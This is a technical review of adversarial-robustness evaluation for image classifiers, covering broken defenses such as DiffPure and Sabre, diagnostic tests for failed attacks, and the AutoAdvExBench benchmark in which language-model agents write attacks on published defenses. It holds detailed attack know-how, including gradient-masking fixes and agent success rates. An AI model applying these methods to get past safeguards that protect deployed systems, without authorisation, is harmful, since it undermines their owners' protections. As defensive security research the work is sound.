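*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why. A diffusion purifier, unlike blurring or JPEG compression, noticeably changes even a clean image. A small change in its input doesn't produce the same change in its output, so the identity gradient points the wrong way.

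### Nine defenses that optimize at test time

Diffusion purifiers are among the defenses that do extra computation on every input. Some of these defenses run an optimization loop to clean the image, and others adjust the network itself. A few months before DiffPure appeared, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of these defenses and also tested each base network without its defense. The results are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, except where marked.

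| Defense | Reported | Croce and colleagues' attack | Base network alone | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable neural ODE | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Closed-loop control (ε = 2/255) | 50%; 34.5% when rebuilt | 5.6% | 0.0% | 59× |
| HD | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% | 46× |
| Anti-adversaries | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Self-supervised purification | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |
| Defense of Qian and colleagues | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% | 4× |
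| AID-purifier | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 40× |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| ADP | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |

Four defenses made their base network less robust, and one made no difference. Three added 4 to 6 points to networks that had almost no robustness. Only ADP added much, but its robustness of 33.7% is still far below what adversarial training achieves without the slowdown.

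The anti-adversary defense could not have worked even in principle, because it leaves the predicted label unchanged. It shifts each image to make the classifier more confident in that label, which flattens the loss and weakens attacks that rely on confidence scores. Croce and colleagues used RayS, an attack that looks only at the predicted label, and got the same accuracy with and without the defense. Transferring adversarial images made with APGD on the base network was a stronger attack, leaving 63.7% accuracy in both cases.

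AutoAttack looked weak in several of the original evaluations, often because of how the designers had used it. They ran it on the base network and then tested the resulting images on the defended one. By default, AutoAttack's software returns the original image when its attack fails. It failed on 53.9% of images for the neural ODE defense's base network, so more than half of the images passed to the defense were unmodified, and the defense's accuracy was 60.9%. When Croce and colleagues ran APGD on the same base network and kept its best attempt for every image, even when the attack failed, accuracy fell to 52.2%. For the defense based on natural supervision, accuracy was 67.0% with transferred AutoAttack images, 63.9% with transferred APGD images, and 58.4% when APGD attacked the full defense using BPDA and EOT.

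Croce and colleagues observed that the best attack differed from defense to defense, but that nearly all the components came from earlier work. Automated search should be good at this kind of problem. Some of the changes still required understanding the defense, including two that A³ does not have as options. Against self-supervised purification, they averaged the gradients at the intermediate images that the purifier produces, which pushed the whole cleaning process toward a wrong answer. Against HD, they computed the attack on a version of the defense with 5 optimization steps instead of 20.

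Two of the nine results have independent checks. For ADP, Croce and colleagues used 10 steps with 200 EOT samples each and left 33.7% accuracy, while Lee and Kim used 200 steps with 20 samples and left 33.48%. Such close results from such different settings suggest that both attacks are near the limit of what gradient attacks can find. AutoAttack left 59.53% on the same defense.

Lee and Kim found that AutoAttack was strong enough against the neural ODE when it used ordinary gradients through the full network. It reduced robust accuracy to 49.28%, lower than Croce and colleagues' transfer attack did. The designers' figure of 57.76% came from AutoAttack with adjoint gradients.

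### How much robustness is left

DiffPure's robust accuracy of about 46% is well below that of adversarial training, but its classifier has 0% robust accuracy without purification. Researchers disagree about how much of that gain is real.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes that robustness to randomness. When the attacker knew the defense's random choices in advance, the purifier had little ability to remove adversarial changes. The usual threat model lets a defense keep its random choices secret, so this isn't a break. It does suggest that the purifier works mostly because attackers can't predict those choices, and that it does little to remove the changes themselves. The paper proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial examples so that it also learns to remove adversarial changes.

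In the original DiffPure paper, Nie and colleagues also tested a version that removes the noise deterministically. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 39.86%, compared with 70.64% for the random version, and they attributed the difference to the protective effect of randomness. But Lee and Kim's attack later lowered the random version's accuracy enough to close more than three-quarters of that gap, so most of it came from AutoAttack's difficulty with the random version.

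Kassis and colleagues go further, arguing that an attacker with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model so that it turns the image into a picture of the wrong class. This undermines the idea that a purifier always moves an image back toward its correct class. They also object to scoring an attack on a single purification, since an attacker may be able to resubmit the image. The conference version of *DiffBreak* concludes that the defense collapses once evaluators account for resubmission.

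Papers on newer purifiers claim better robustness. *TARO* reports that its method, which adjusts the image over several noise levels, stays substantially more robust under the low-frequency attack that reduced the DiffPure variant to 0.0%. It also reports that the method resisted adversarial images computed on that variant. The second result is weak evidence, since images made to fool one purifier may not fool another. The first depends on how well the attack was adapted to the new method, and designers have a poor record of adapting attacks to their own defenses.

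*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tests purifiers on the web pages that AI agents view, with an evaluation that takes the earlier failures into account. The attack computes exact gradients through every denoising step, and rescoring it with 32 fresh random draws changed the main results by at most 2.6 points. On 20 pages, a longer attack with an added restart lowered one purifier's accuracy by only a further 2.5 points but another's by 15.0, so the shorter attack had been much weaker than it could have been against the second purifier.

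They also checked for gradient masking by raising ε to 128/255 on 10 pages, and the two purifiers still kept 30% and 35% accuracy. At that limit an attacker can turn every page a uniform gray, an argument Tramèr and colleagues used against error-correcting codes. The attack was therefore missing adversarial examples even at this ε, unless an agent that sees only gray would still choose correctly about a third of the time.

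### Whether AutoAttack failed

AutoAttack overstated the neural ODE's robustness by 8.5 points because it used adjoint gradients. Replacing those gradients corrected the estimate without any other change to the attack.

Correct gradients alone would not have been enough for AutoAttack to test DiffPure properly. When both attacks used Lee and Kim's surrogate, DiffPure's accuracy was still 17 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD. PGD had twice as many steps, but AutoAttack also stops working on an image after the first misclassification, which may be due to chance. Kang and colleagues built DiffAttack inside the AutoAttack software, with the same step sizes and number of steps, but kept improving images that the model had already misclassified. AutoAttack's core method could therefore be used against DiffPure, but only after someone supplied the gradients and removed the early stop.

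An automated tool could have caught the gradient error with a cheap test. Fix the defense's random choices, pick a direction $v$, and move the image a tiny distance $h$ each way. If the gradient is right, it should predict the change in the loss:

$$\frac{L(x+hv)-L(x-hv)}{2h}\approx\nabla_x L(x)\cdot v.$$

This test requires only two extra runs of the defense per direction and no knowledge of how the defense works. It would not detect a correct gradient that is useless to the attacker, as in k-winners-take-all. Square Attack, the check that Nie and colleagues chose, was inconclusive because a purifier's random noise disrupts it too.

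Finding a replacement for the bad gradient is harder. A³ could try deleting the purifier or replacing it with the identity function, but both approaches produced weak attacks on DiffPure. Accuracy was still 89.58% on AutoAttack images computed on the classifier alone, and 81.45% under BPDA. A³ can also train a small network to imitate a component, but that network has only two convolution layers and is unlikely to reproduce a diffusion model. The surrogate that worked was the same purifier with fewer steps. A tool could search over the number of steps if it could detect the loop in the code and determine that shortening it would give roughly the same output.

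Compute would be an obstacle even then. At the speed Kang and colleagues measured, one exact gradient through 100 denoising steps takes about half a second per image, so an attack with 100 steps and 20 samples takes about 18 minutes. A³'s time limit of at most 3 seconds per image would allow five or six gradients. Without the limit, its usual search of 11,200 single-image attacks would take about 140 days on one graphics card. Shortening the purifier would reduce this time in proportion to the number of denoising steps removed, so finding the right surrogate matters even more for a program than for a person who runs only a few attacks.

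## Why automated attacks fall short: arguments, ablations and diagnostic tests

A³ could not have broken DiffPure with its published library and time limit. Researchers disagree about whether a better tool would fix such failures. Tramèr and colleagues argue that no tool can evaluate every defense, while Yao and colleagues think a program can take over much of an expert's work.

### Whether a tool could evaluate every defense

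Tramèr and colleagues argue, in an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", that for any proposed attack, someone can "build a non-robust defense that prevents that attack". They also advise using attacks designed for earlier defenses only as a sanity check on a new defense.

Three of AutoAttack's four attacks need gradients, so a defense can make it fail by masking gradients and adding enough randomness to disrupt the fourth, Square Attack. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes such a defense, which chooses at random among networks that mask their gradients. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, the defense kept 90.8% accuracy under the full AutoAttack but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack.

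The theorem also covers A³, because a search program with a fixed library and time limit is a fixed procedure. A defender could defeat it just by making the model so slow that every useful attack exceeds the limit. The theorem applies equally to any procedure an expert writes down in advance, so the expert's advantage is being able to write a new attack after seeing the defense.

The theorem is about defenses that someone could build, and it doesn't show how often a search fails on the defenses people propose. Most designers try to stop attacks in general rather than fool one particular tool.

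Yao and colleagues reply that manual attacks mostly recombine known parts, and that a program can search the combinations. Tramèr and colleagues' own account supports this. They write that the techniques needed to evaluate defenses properly already existed, and they blame weak evaluations on poor methodology.

However, the right components are easier to list after the defenses have been broken. Much of A³'s library comes from earlier manual attacks, and three of the thirteen defenses are also among its test models. A fairer test would freeze the library and run the tool only on defenses published afterward, which nobody seems to have done. Later manual breaks suggest that the results would be mixed. Changing settings accounted for more than half of the effect against the "ensemble everything everywhere" defense, but the best attacks on random transformations and randomized ensembles used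 components that A³ lacks.

### What A³'s ablations measure

Yao and colleagues also ran ablations, experiments that remove or restrict one part of a system to see how much it contributes.

To measure the value of tuning, they limited A³ to four attacks (FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and C&W) with their usual losses, and let it search only over the settings. They compared the result with the best of the same four attacks at the software's default settings. Tuning lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points on average across nine models. The gain was 17.7 points for ensemble diversity and 10.7 for k-winners-take-all, but 0.3 points or less for three models, including the network of Madry and colleagues. (The paper gives the largest gain as 17.3, which is actually the accuracy that remained.)

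On seven of the nine models, the best tuned attack was PGD, typically with larger steps and at least 60 of them instead of 40. The experts had made the same two changes to the attack on ensemble diversity. Since the baseline was untuned, the 5.5 points measure the gain from tuning, and a careful person might have achieved the same gain.

The choice of loss mattered less on average. When A³ could use only untargeted cross-entropy and L1 losses on raw class scores, its search score fell by 3%. This score ranks attacks on a small sample, so the drop doesn't translate directly into points of robust accuracy. With the full choice of losses, A³ picked the hinge and DLR losses more often than cross-entropy. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training with cross-entropy can make a model resistant to attacks that use that loss but not to attacks that use others.

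Yao and colleagues also compared the three stand-ins that A³ can use for BPDA, running APGD with cross-entropy for 50 steps each time. For thermometer encoding, the identity function left 18.5% accuracy, a single convolution layer left 8.9%, and two layers left 3.7%. For JPEG compression and a reverse sigmoid on the energy-based classifier, the choice made little difference, with accuracy between 84.0% and 86.2%. They attribute A³'s ten-point lead over AutoAttack on that classifier mainly to deleting the reverse sigmoid.

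Finally, they made the search space four times larger by adding eight attacks that pick random points and four dummy losses. These are averages over eight models:

| Search | Combinations tried per attack | Average robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original space | 64 | 9.96% |
| Original space, half as many images | 64 | 10.12% |
| Four times larger space | 64 | 10.30% |
| Four times larger space | 96 | 9.97% |

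The larger space thus needed 1.5 times the runtime to reach the same average. That is encouraging for a tool meant to grow as experts invent new attacks, but the added attacks were useless by design, and a search can discard such attacks quickly. A new attack that is slow, or that works on only one kind of defense, would be harder to judge from 100 images. The effect also varied by defense. Accuracy on k-winners-take-all rose from 11.11% to 13.02% in the larger space and fell back to 11.09% with more trials, while accuracy on ensemble diversity rose from 3.94% to 4.43% and did not fall with more trials.

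### Five causes of failure

The simplest reason an automated search falls short is that it lacks a building block the attack needs. For example, A³ cannot construct the line search that experts used against Hu and colleagues' detector, however long it runs.

The loss may also fail to track whether the attack succeeds. The original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training, for example, could raise the score of a detector that played no part in the model's decision. Tramèr and colleagues instead fixed the target class in advance. They decided against raising the score of the detector for whichever wrong class the classifier currently predicts, because the attack loses its progress whenever the prediction switches to a different wrong class. A³ ranks attacks mainly by whether they succeed, so its search can at least discard a loss that tracks success poorly.

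Sometimes the tool's library contains the right attack, but the tool has too little compute to use it. This happened with k-winners-take-all at ε = 4/255, where A³ needed a time limit of 30 seconds per image instead of 1.

A tool may also fail to model a detector. A³ did not model the detector by Stutz and colleagues, so it could only keep running attacks until some happened to evade detection.

The last cause is a wrong gradient or some other bug. DiffPure's adjoint gradients weakened every gradient attack that relied on them, so adding more such attacks would not have corrected the result. Errors like this can be hard to remove, as the defense Sabre shows.

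### Sabre

Diallo and Patras presented Sabre at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. Sabre filters noise out of an input before an adversarially trained network classifies it. They claimed it cut the success rate of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 from 29% to 11%.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that Sabre's published results already contained warning signs. Sabre kept about 92.66% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a perturbation large enough to turn every image gray. A speech model with Sabre was more accurate under 20 steps of PGD (95.68%) than on clean recordings (83.57%). On some tests, 100 steps of PGD also did worse than a single gradient step. Carlini gave GPT-4 a checklist for evaluations and a screenshot of the Sabre paper, and it explained what was wrong with the first two results. He had told it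 which figure or paragraph to look at, so this doesn't show that it would have found the problems unaided.

Diallo and Patras called Sabre robust to adaptive attacks, by which they meant that AutoAttack succeeded no more often than PGD. But AutoAttack does not adapt to a defense, and Croce and Hein had described it as a complement to adaptive attacks. Agreement between two gradient attacks is also weak evidence of robustness if both use the same faulty gradient. Standard AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which needs no gradient and should have been unaffected by this problem. Square Attack may have been weak against Sabre for another reason, or Diallo and Patras may have run AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses, which omits it.

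Carlini broke the released code, and then broke each of three revisions:

| Code | Problem | Carlini's change | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | BPDA replaced the gradient of a filter that was already differentiable | Remove BPDA | 0% |
| First revision | A rounding step had a gradient that pointed the wrong way | Add BPDA | 0% |
| Second revision | Rounding to eight levels made the gradient zero | Skip the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
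| Third revision | Unknown, but PGD raised accuracy to 100% | Reverse the direction of every step | 4% |

The rounding function in the first revision looked like a staircase whose steps sloped slightly downward. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny downward slope sent it in the wrong direction. Carlini had to train the CIFAR-10 model for that test himself because Diallo and Patras had not yet released theirs. On handwritten digits, the same revision turned every pixel black or white. The attack succeeded 21% of the time there, compared with a published figure of 13% for that kind of rounding without Sabre.

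Diallo and Patras accepted the first break. They said the rounding had always been part of the defense, but later released a version without it, which they said matched the original experiments. They also replied that designing attacks specifically against Sabre was outside the scope of their paper. Carlini sent adversarial examples for the final version, but Diallo and Patras did not check them.

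A finite-difference test of the gradient would have caught the bug in the original code, because the BPDA gradient did not match the filter. It would have missed the problem in the first two revisions, where the gradient was correct but useless. A³ can replace or delete a rounding step, so it might have broken those revisions. But it has no option to remove BPDA from a defense's own code or run PGD backward.

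### Planting an adversarial example

When an attack rarely succeeds, either the model is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, tell the two apart by changing the model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checking whether the attack finds one. They call this the binarization test. For a clean image $x$, it works as follows:

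1. Draw random altered copies of $x$. Some are inner points, at a distance below $\xi\epsilon$ with $\xi<1$, and at least one is a boundary point at distance exactly $\epsilon$.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer, and call this part $f^*$. Train a new last layer $g$ to put $x$ and the inner points in class 0 and the boundary points in class 1.
3. Skip the image if $g$ cannot separate the two groups perfectly. Otherwise, every boundary point is an adversarial example for the new model $h=g\circ f^*$.
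4. Run the original attack on $h$ and record whether it changes the answer for $x$.

The score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and an attack passes if it scores at least 95%. Because $f^*$ is unchanged, any part of it that hides the gradient remains.

To check that the test is not too easy, Zimmermann and colleagues also try about as many random points as the attack makes queries. If random guessing does about as well as the attack, passing the test means little. They can make the test harder by adding inner points or by moving the new class boundary closer to the planted example. When they did this for the restricted-hidden-space defense, the scores of PGD and APGD fell, while FAB still found an adversarial example every time. FAB was also the strongest of the three against the real defense, where it left 0.71% accuracy, compared with 8.16% for APGD and 32.32% for PGD.

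A detector requires two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the planted example. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass, because the detector was built for a different task and may reject almost nothing in this test. The inverted version therefore plants an example that the detector rejects, and the attack must find a rejected example. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both versions.

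The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defenses failed the test. Experts had already broken nine of the 11, and Zimmermann and colleagues went on to break the other two:

- The attack on a training method by Sarkar and colleagues scored only 4%. The evaluation code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After fixing this and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, they got a perfect score, and the defense's accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.
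- The attack on a detector by Yang and colleagues scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one, because it ignored the detector. A new attack also matched the internal features of a normal image. It scored 99% and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In the evaluation of EMPIR, the attack worked correctly but was set to move away from the model's predicted label instead of the true one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified model is always right on the clean image, where the two labels are therefore the same. For feature-scattering adversarial training, random guessing passed the test more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

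For four defenses, even the improved attack scored below 95% on the test. Two of those attacks came from AutoAttack's collection. They had lowered accuracy sharply, but a stronger attack probably exists. A search tool could use the test score to decide whether to keep looking, instead of stopping after a fixed number of attacks. However, someone would have to adapt the test to defenses with an unusual last layer, which may be impossible for some generative classifiers. Passing the test also shows only that an attack can find the planted adversarial examples, and the real ones may be harder to find.

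### Monitoring the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, look for trouble while a gradient attack runs. Their software checks for six problems:

| Problem | How the software detects it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 points very close to the image | Average over nearby points or random choices |
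| Discarded success | The attack fooled the model along the way but returned a later image that does not | Return the best image found |
| Stopped too early | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last ten steps | More or larger steps |
| Failed transfer | The image fools the surrogate but not the defended model | Attack a loss or surrogate that includes the whole defense |
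| Stuck search | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | A different loss |

The versions of PGD in four of the most widely used attack libraries returned the last image even when an earlier one had fooled the model, so they could discard a successful attack.

Pintor and colleagues tested the checks on seven defenses, using 100 images for each. They found at least one problem in every original evaluation. Fixing the attacks lowered the defenses' accuracy under attack from 32–95% to 0–9%. The checks detected no problem with PGD on an undefended network or on one adversarially trained network. But most of the seven defenses were already known to be weak, so earlier successful attacks could guide the fixes. Two of the six fixes still need a person, because they require a new loss or a better surrogate.

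The remaining 9% was for k-winners-take-all, where the software still reported unfinished and stuck attacks after the repairs. Those reports were justified, because the 2020 experts had reached 0.16% on their version of the defense.

The checks also exposed weaknesses in APGD, the main component of AutoAttack. On Deep Neural Rejection, a defense that adds a "reject" class to the classifier, APGD reduced accuracy to 2% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 20% with the DLR loss. DLR divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest class scores, which is almost zero for unusual images because this defense gives them nearly equal scores for every class. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, an attack using DLR failed on two of ten images.

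However, a search can get stuck even when the robustness figure is roughly right. Pintor and colleagues ran APGD on six more models: five adversarially trained classifiers and the detector of Stutz and colleagues. Attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on some images for all six, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. Stronger attacks have confirmed this for the detector. But for one of the classifiers, the network of Carmon and colleagues, several attacks found by automated search have lowered accuracy by less than 0.2 points from AutoAttack's figure. An attack can get stuck far from the original image, in regions that don't matter when ε is 8/255.

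AutoAttack now prints warnings, partly inspired by this work, when it encounters randomness or zero gradients. A zero-gradient warning should have caught Sabre's second revision, but not the first, whose gradient was misleading but nonzero. RobustBench flags a model when Square Attack reduces its accuracy more than the gradient attacks do, because that suggests masked gradients. This check depends on Square Attack working well, so a model that combines masked gradients with randomness can avoid the flag. The check also missed both MeanSparse models.

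## Benchmark evidence on language-model agents that design attacks

Fixing a failed attack often means rewriting code, which a language-model agent can do and A³ cannot. The agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing code and running programs, and it chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. It could therefore write a loss that no library contains, or find the bug that made an earlier attack fail. It can also start from the files that a defense's designers released, whereas a person has to give A³ a working model.

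The drawback of this freedom is that an agent can keep working on code that never runs and end up with no attack. A³ builds its sequences from attacks that already run, so its search nearly always returns an attack.

### GPT-4 as a programmer

In 2023, Carlini broke AI-Guardian, a defense published that year at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, without writing any of the attack code himself. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, he describes telling GPT-4 what to implement and having it write the code. Under the attack, the defense was no more robust than an undefended network. At times GPT-4 turned a vague instruction into code faster than Carlini thought he could have written it.

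But Carlini had noticed warning signs in the published evaluation, and he directed the attack throughout. The experiment showed that a language model could do an expert's programming, but not that it could work out how to break a defense.

### How AutoAdvExBench tests an agent

Two years later, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether agents could do the whole job. Their benchmark has 75 defenses in two groups:

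- **24 exercises.** These come from a self-study course on evaluating robustness that Carlini and Kurakin published in 2020. The code is short and easy to analyze, much like the practice problems in capture-the-flag (CTF) security contests.
- **51 real-world defenses.** This is code for defenses from research papers, not from commercial products. The papers date from 2015 to 2024.

For the second group, the researchers wanted varied defenses that others could reproduce. They avoided including many papers that slightly improved the same approach, and the designers of many defenses helped them get the code working correctly. Their list has 46 papers, but two appear twice. Some defenses also have several entries in the results, including three each for Mixup inference and Sabre.

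An agent may receive the paper, the source code, a working implementation of the defense, 1,000 images and the limit ε on how much it can change them. This limit is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for handwritten digits. The agent has to return altered versions of the images within the limit. The benchmark scores those images, not the agent's report of its success, and doesn't limit computation or failed attempts.

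In early experiments, giving the agent the paper on the defense did not help and sometimes made the attack worse. The researchers attribute this to the agent usually getting stuck before a description of the defense would have been useful. Human experts may not lose much without the paper either. Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that studying what an implementation does is often more useful than reading its designers' explanation.

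An agent breaks a defense if its attack reduces the model's accuracy to less than half of its clean accuracy. A model with 90% clean accuracy, for example, must fall below 45%. This rule is easy to apply, but it does not require a strong attack. One version of Mixup inference counts as broken at 32.5% accuracy, even though a better attack might have lowered it much further.

The rule also makes a perfect score impossible. At least five of the 51 defenses are ordinary adversarially trained networks. Good ones keep more than half of their clean accuracy under every known attack, so an agent that estimated their robustness exactly would get no credit.

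### The four-step agent

The researchers first gave three language models each defense's paper and source code and asked for an attack. None broke any defense, even with eight attempts each. When the models could run their code and correct errors up to 30 times, the best model broke three defenses. Agents built for general programming problems did not do much better, because the errors in this task differed from the ones they were designed to fix.

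The researchers then built an agent that works through four tasks in order:

1. It wraps the defense in a function that takes an image and returns a probability for each class.
2. It makes that function differentiable, replacing any component that blocks the gradient.
3. It takes a single gradient step (FGSM) to check that the gradient points in a useful direction.
4. It extends this to an attack with many steps, such as PGD, and returns the resulting images.

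The agent can test its work at each stage. A run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the language model.

The model can write any code, but the four tasks steer it toward PGD on a repaired version of the defense. None of the tasks prompts it to try a gradient-free attack, which is how the experts broke k-winners-take-all, or to design a procedure like the line search used against Hu and colleagues' detector. The agent's failures are therefore weak evidence about what a differently designed agent could do with the same language model.

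### How many defenses the agents broke

The published success rates differ because the paper changed between its preprint and the version presented at ICML 2025.

| Version | Attacker | Exercises broken | Real-world defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% or 17% |
| Preprint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Preprint | Any of six agents | 83% | 27% |
| ICML | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
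| ICML | Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| ICML | Ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The third row is calculated from the preprint's individual results, in which at least one agent broke 20 of the 24 exercises and 14 of the 51 real-world defenses.

For the same agent on the real-world defenses, the preprint reports 6 of 51 (given as 13%) in the text but 9 of 51 (17%) in a figure caption. The individual results support six, so the caption is probably wrong.

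Even six of 51 rounds to 12%, and no whole number out of 51 rounds to 13% or 30%. The ICML percentages fit a total of 46 better, since 6, 14 and 17 out of 46 round to 13%, 30% and 37%. The researchers may have divided by the number of papers. If so, the ICML ensemble broke only about three more real-world defenses than the preprint's six agents broke between them.

The lay summary of *AutoAdvExBench* describes the ensemble as the strongest combination of agents, which probably means that a defense counts as broken if any agent in the ensemble succeeds. A single agent's success rate is likely to be closer to Opus 4's 30%.

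Carlini and colleagues interpret the difference between the two groups as evidence that real code is much harder to attack than exercise code. In research code, the weakness may be buried in a thousand lines of unrelated code. This is probably a large part of the explanation, but the two groups also contain different defenses. Some of the real-world defenses are robust, whereas a course on attacking defenses has good reason to choose ones that students can break. A cleaner experiment would give agents the same defenses twice, once in the original code and once in a short re-implementation.

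### Where the agents got stuck

The preprint counts how many of the 51 real-world defenses each agent got through at each step:

| Step completed | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the defense | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Many-step attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
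| Average robust accuracy | 72.7% | 76.6% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

Returning the images unchanged would leave an average accuracy of 85.8%.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 defenses, and on 20 of them it never reached the point of attacking a working version. The most common cause was complicated image processing in ordinary Python, which is hard to convert into operations that neural-network software can differentiate. With some randomized defenses, the agent produced a correct version but did not recognize that it was correct, because the version's random outputs did not match the reference exactly.

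Old software was another obstacle. Sixteen of the defenses use the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and no agent broke any of them. The agents kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. If all sixteen belong to the real-world group, the six agents together broke 14 of the remaining 35 defenses, or 40%. A person could translate the old code, but that would remove part of the work the benchmark is meant to measure.

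Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on another nine defenses at the second step, almost always because a component had no obvious differentiable replacement. It failed on nine more at the third step because the gradient was useless. In one case, the agent wrapped an entire non-differentiable operation in a block and wrote a custom gradient that just returned the sum of the input pixels. This meets the software's requirement for a gradient but contains no information about how to fool the classifier.

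The agent failed at the last step on only two defenses. When a defense masked its gradients so that PGD changed the input but made no progress, the agent never found the right fix. Diagnosing this kind of failure was the experts' greatest strength in 2020, and that skill would distinguish an agent from a parameter search.

The OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did worse overall than the Claude models. OpenAI's o1 got more defenses running than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and made more of them differentiable, but broke half as many. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also succeeded less often when o3-mini advised it after every five actions. The researchers suspect that reasoning models need a different kind of agent, so these results do not rule out that longer reasoning helps in designing attacks.

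### Agents and experts on the same defenses

The benchmark includes six of the thirteen defenses that experts broke in 2020. The agents broke two of them, k-winners-take-all and Mixup inference, and failed on EMPIR, error-correcting codes, the cross-entropy defense and Hu and colleagues' detector. The benchmark also includes most of the test-time defenses that Croce and colleagues attacked, as well as DiffPure and "ensemble everything everywhere".

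The table compares the designers' figures and the manual results with the lowest accuracy that any of the preprint's agents reached. All the results appear to be for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 or very close to it.

| Defense | No attack | Designers' figure | Best agent | Manual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Self-supervised purification | 86.5% | 51.02% | 6.4% | 3.7% |
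| Anti-adversaries | 84.9% | 79.2% | 65.3% | 63.7% |
| HD | 89.8% | 65.70% | 66.7% | 61.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' detector | 49.1% | – | 36.4% | 0% |
| Reversal with natural supervision | 88.9% | 63.83% | 89.5% | 58.4% |
| Stable neural ODE | 94.4% | 57.76% | 90.9% | 52.2% |
| Defense of Qian and colleagues | 91.3% | 65.07% | 64.4% | 12.6% |
| ADP | 85.3% | 69.71% | 85.5% | 33.5% |
| Error-correcting codes | 89.0% | 57% | 62.9% | Under 5% |
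| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 72% | 83.7% | 10.9% |
| DiffPure | 91.1% | 70.64% | No attack | 46.84% |
| Cross-entropy defense | 94.0% | 31.4% | No attack | Under 0.5% |

The "no attack" column gives clean accuracy as measured by the benchmark. The agents and the experts may have attacked different trained networks, so gaps of a few points mean little. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, a website for browsing the agents' logs, lists the two settings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the opposite order from the preprint, so it is unclear which setting produced which score. This does not affect the best result for each defense.

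The agents came within 6 points of the experts on the first four defenses and fell at least 31 points short on the rest. Among the four close results, those for k-winners-take-all and self-supervised purification are better evidence of skill, since the designers of both defenses had overestimated their robustness by about 50 points. The anti-adversary defense adds no robustness to its base network, and HD slightly reduces it, so an attacker who deals only with the base network already does nearly as well as an expert.

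On eight of the twelve defenses whose designers reported accuracy under their own attack, the best agent either produced no attack or produced one that left accuracy higher than the designers' attack did. Designers usually overstate the robustness of their defenses, and an evaluation by these agents would often have overstated it further.

AutoAttack, a fixed tool, also did better than the best agent on several of these defenses once a person had set it up. It reduced accuracy to below 62% on the cross-entropy defense, the neural ODE, ADP and "ensemble everything everywhere", while the best agent left accuracy at 83% or higher on all four. Neither version of the benchmark paper appears to report AutoAttack's results on all 51 defenses. Those results would show how much an agent adds to the simplest automatic test.

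An agent could prepare the code, and A³ or AutoAttack could then choose the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 22 defenses differentiable but broke only 11 of them. Running A³ or AutoAttack on the other 11 would show whether Claude's gradients were bad or its attacks were weak.

The table omits mixup inference because the comparison would be misleading. The agents reduced the accuracy of its three versions to 1.9%, 15.6% and 32.5%, all below the experts' 43.9%. But the experts attacked a version built on an adversarially trained network, and the version that fell to 1.9% almost certainly wasn't built on one.

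Carlini broke the honeypot detector in about two and a half hours, but the agents that returned images for it left its accuracy unchanged at 37.7%.

### Whether published breaks helped the agents

The training data for language models includes text and code from the internet, where many attacks on these defenses are published. Tramèr and colleagues released the code for all of their attacks in 2020, and the exercises had been public for more than four years by the time of the benchmark. An agent that succeeds may therefore be reproducing an expert's attack from its training data instead of designing one.

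Carlini and colleagues chose this task partly because they think it tests how well a model generalizes to new forms of attack, not just how well it recalls old ones. This argument is weak for defenses with well-known breaks. Of the 14 real-world defenses that the preprint's agents broke, at least seven already had published manual attacks: k-winners-take-all, self-supervised purification, two versions of Sabre, and all three versions of Mixup inference.

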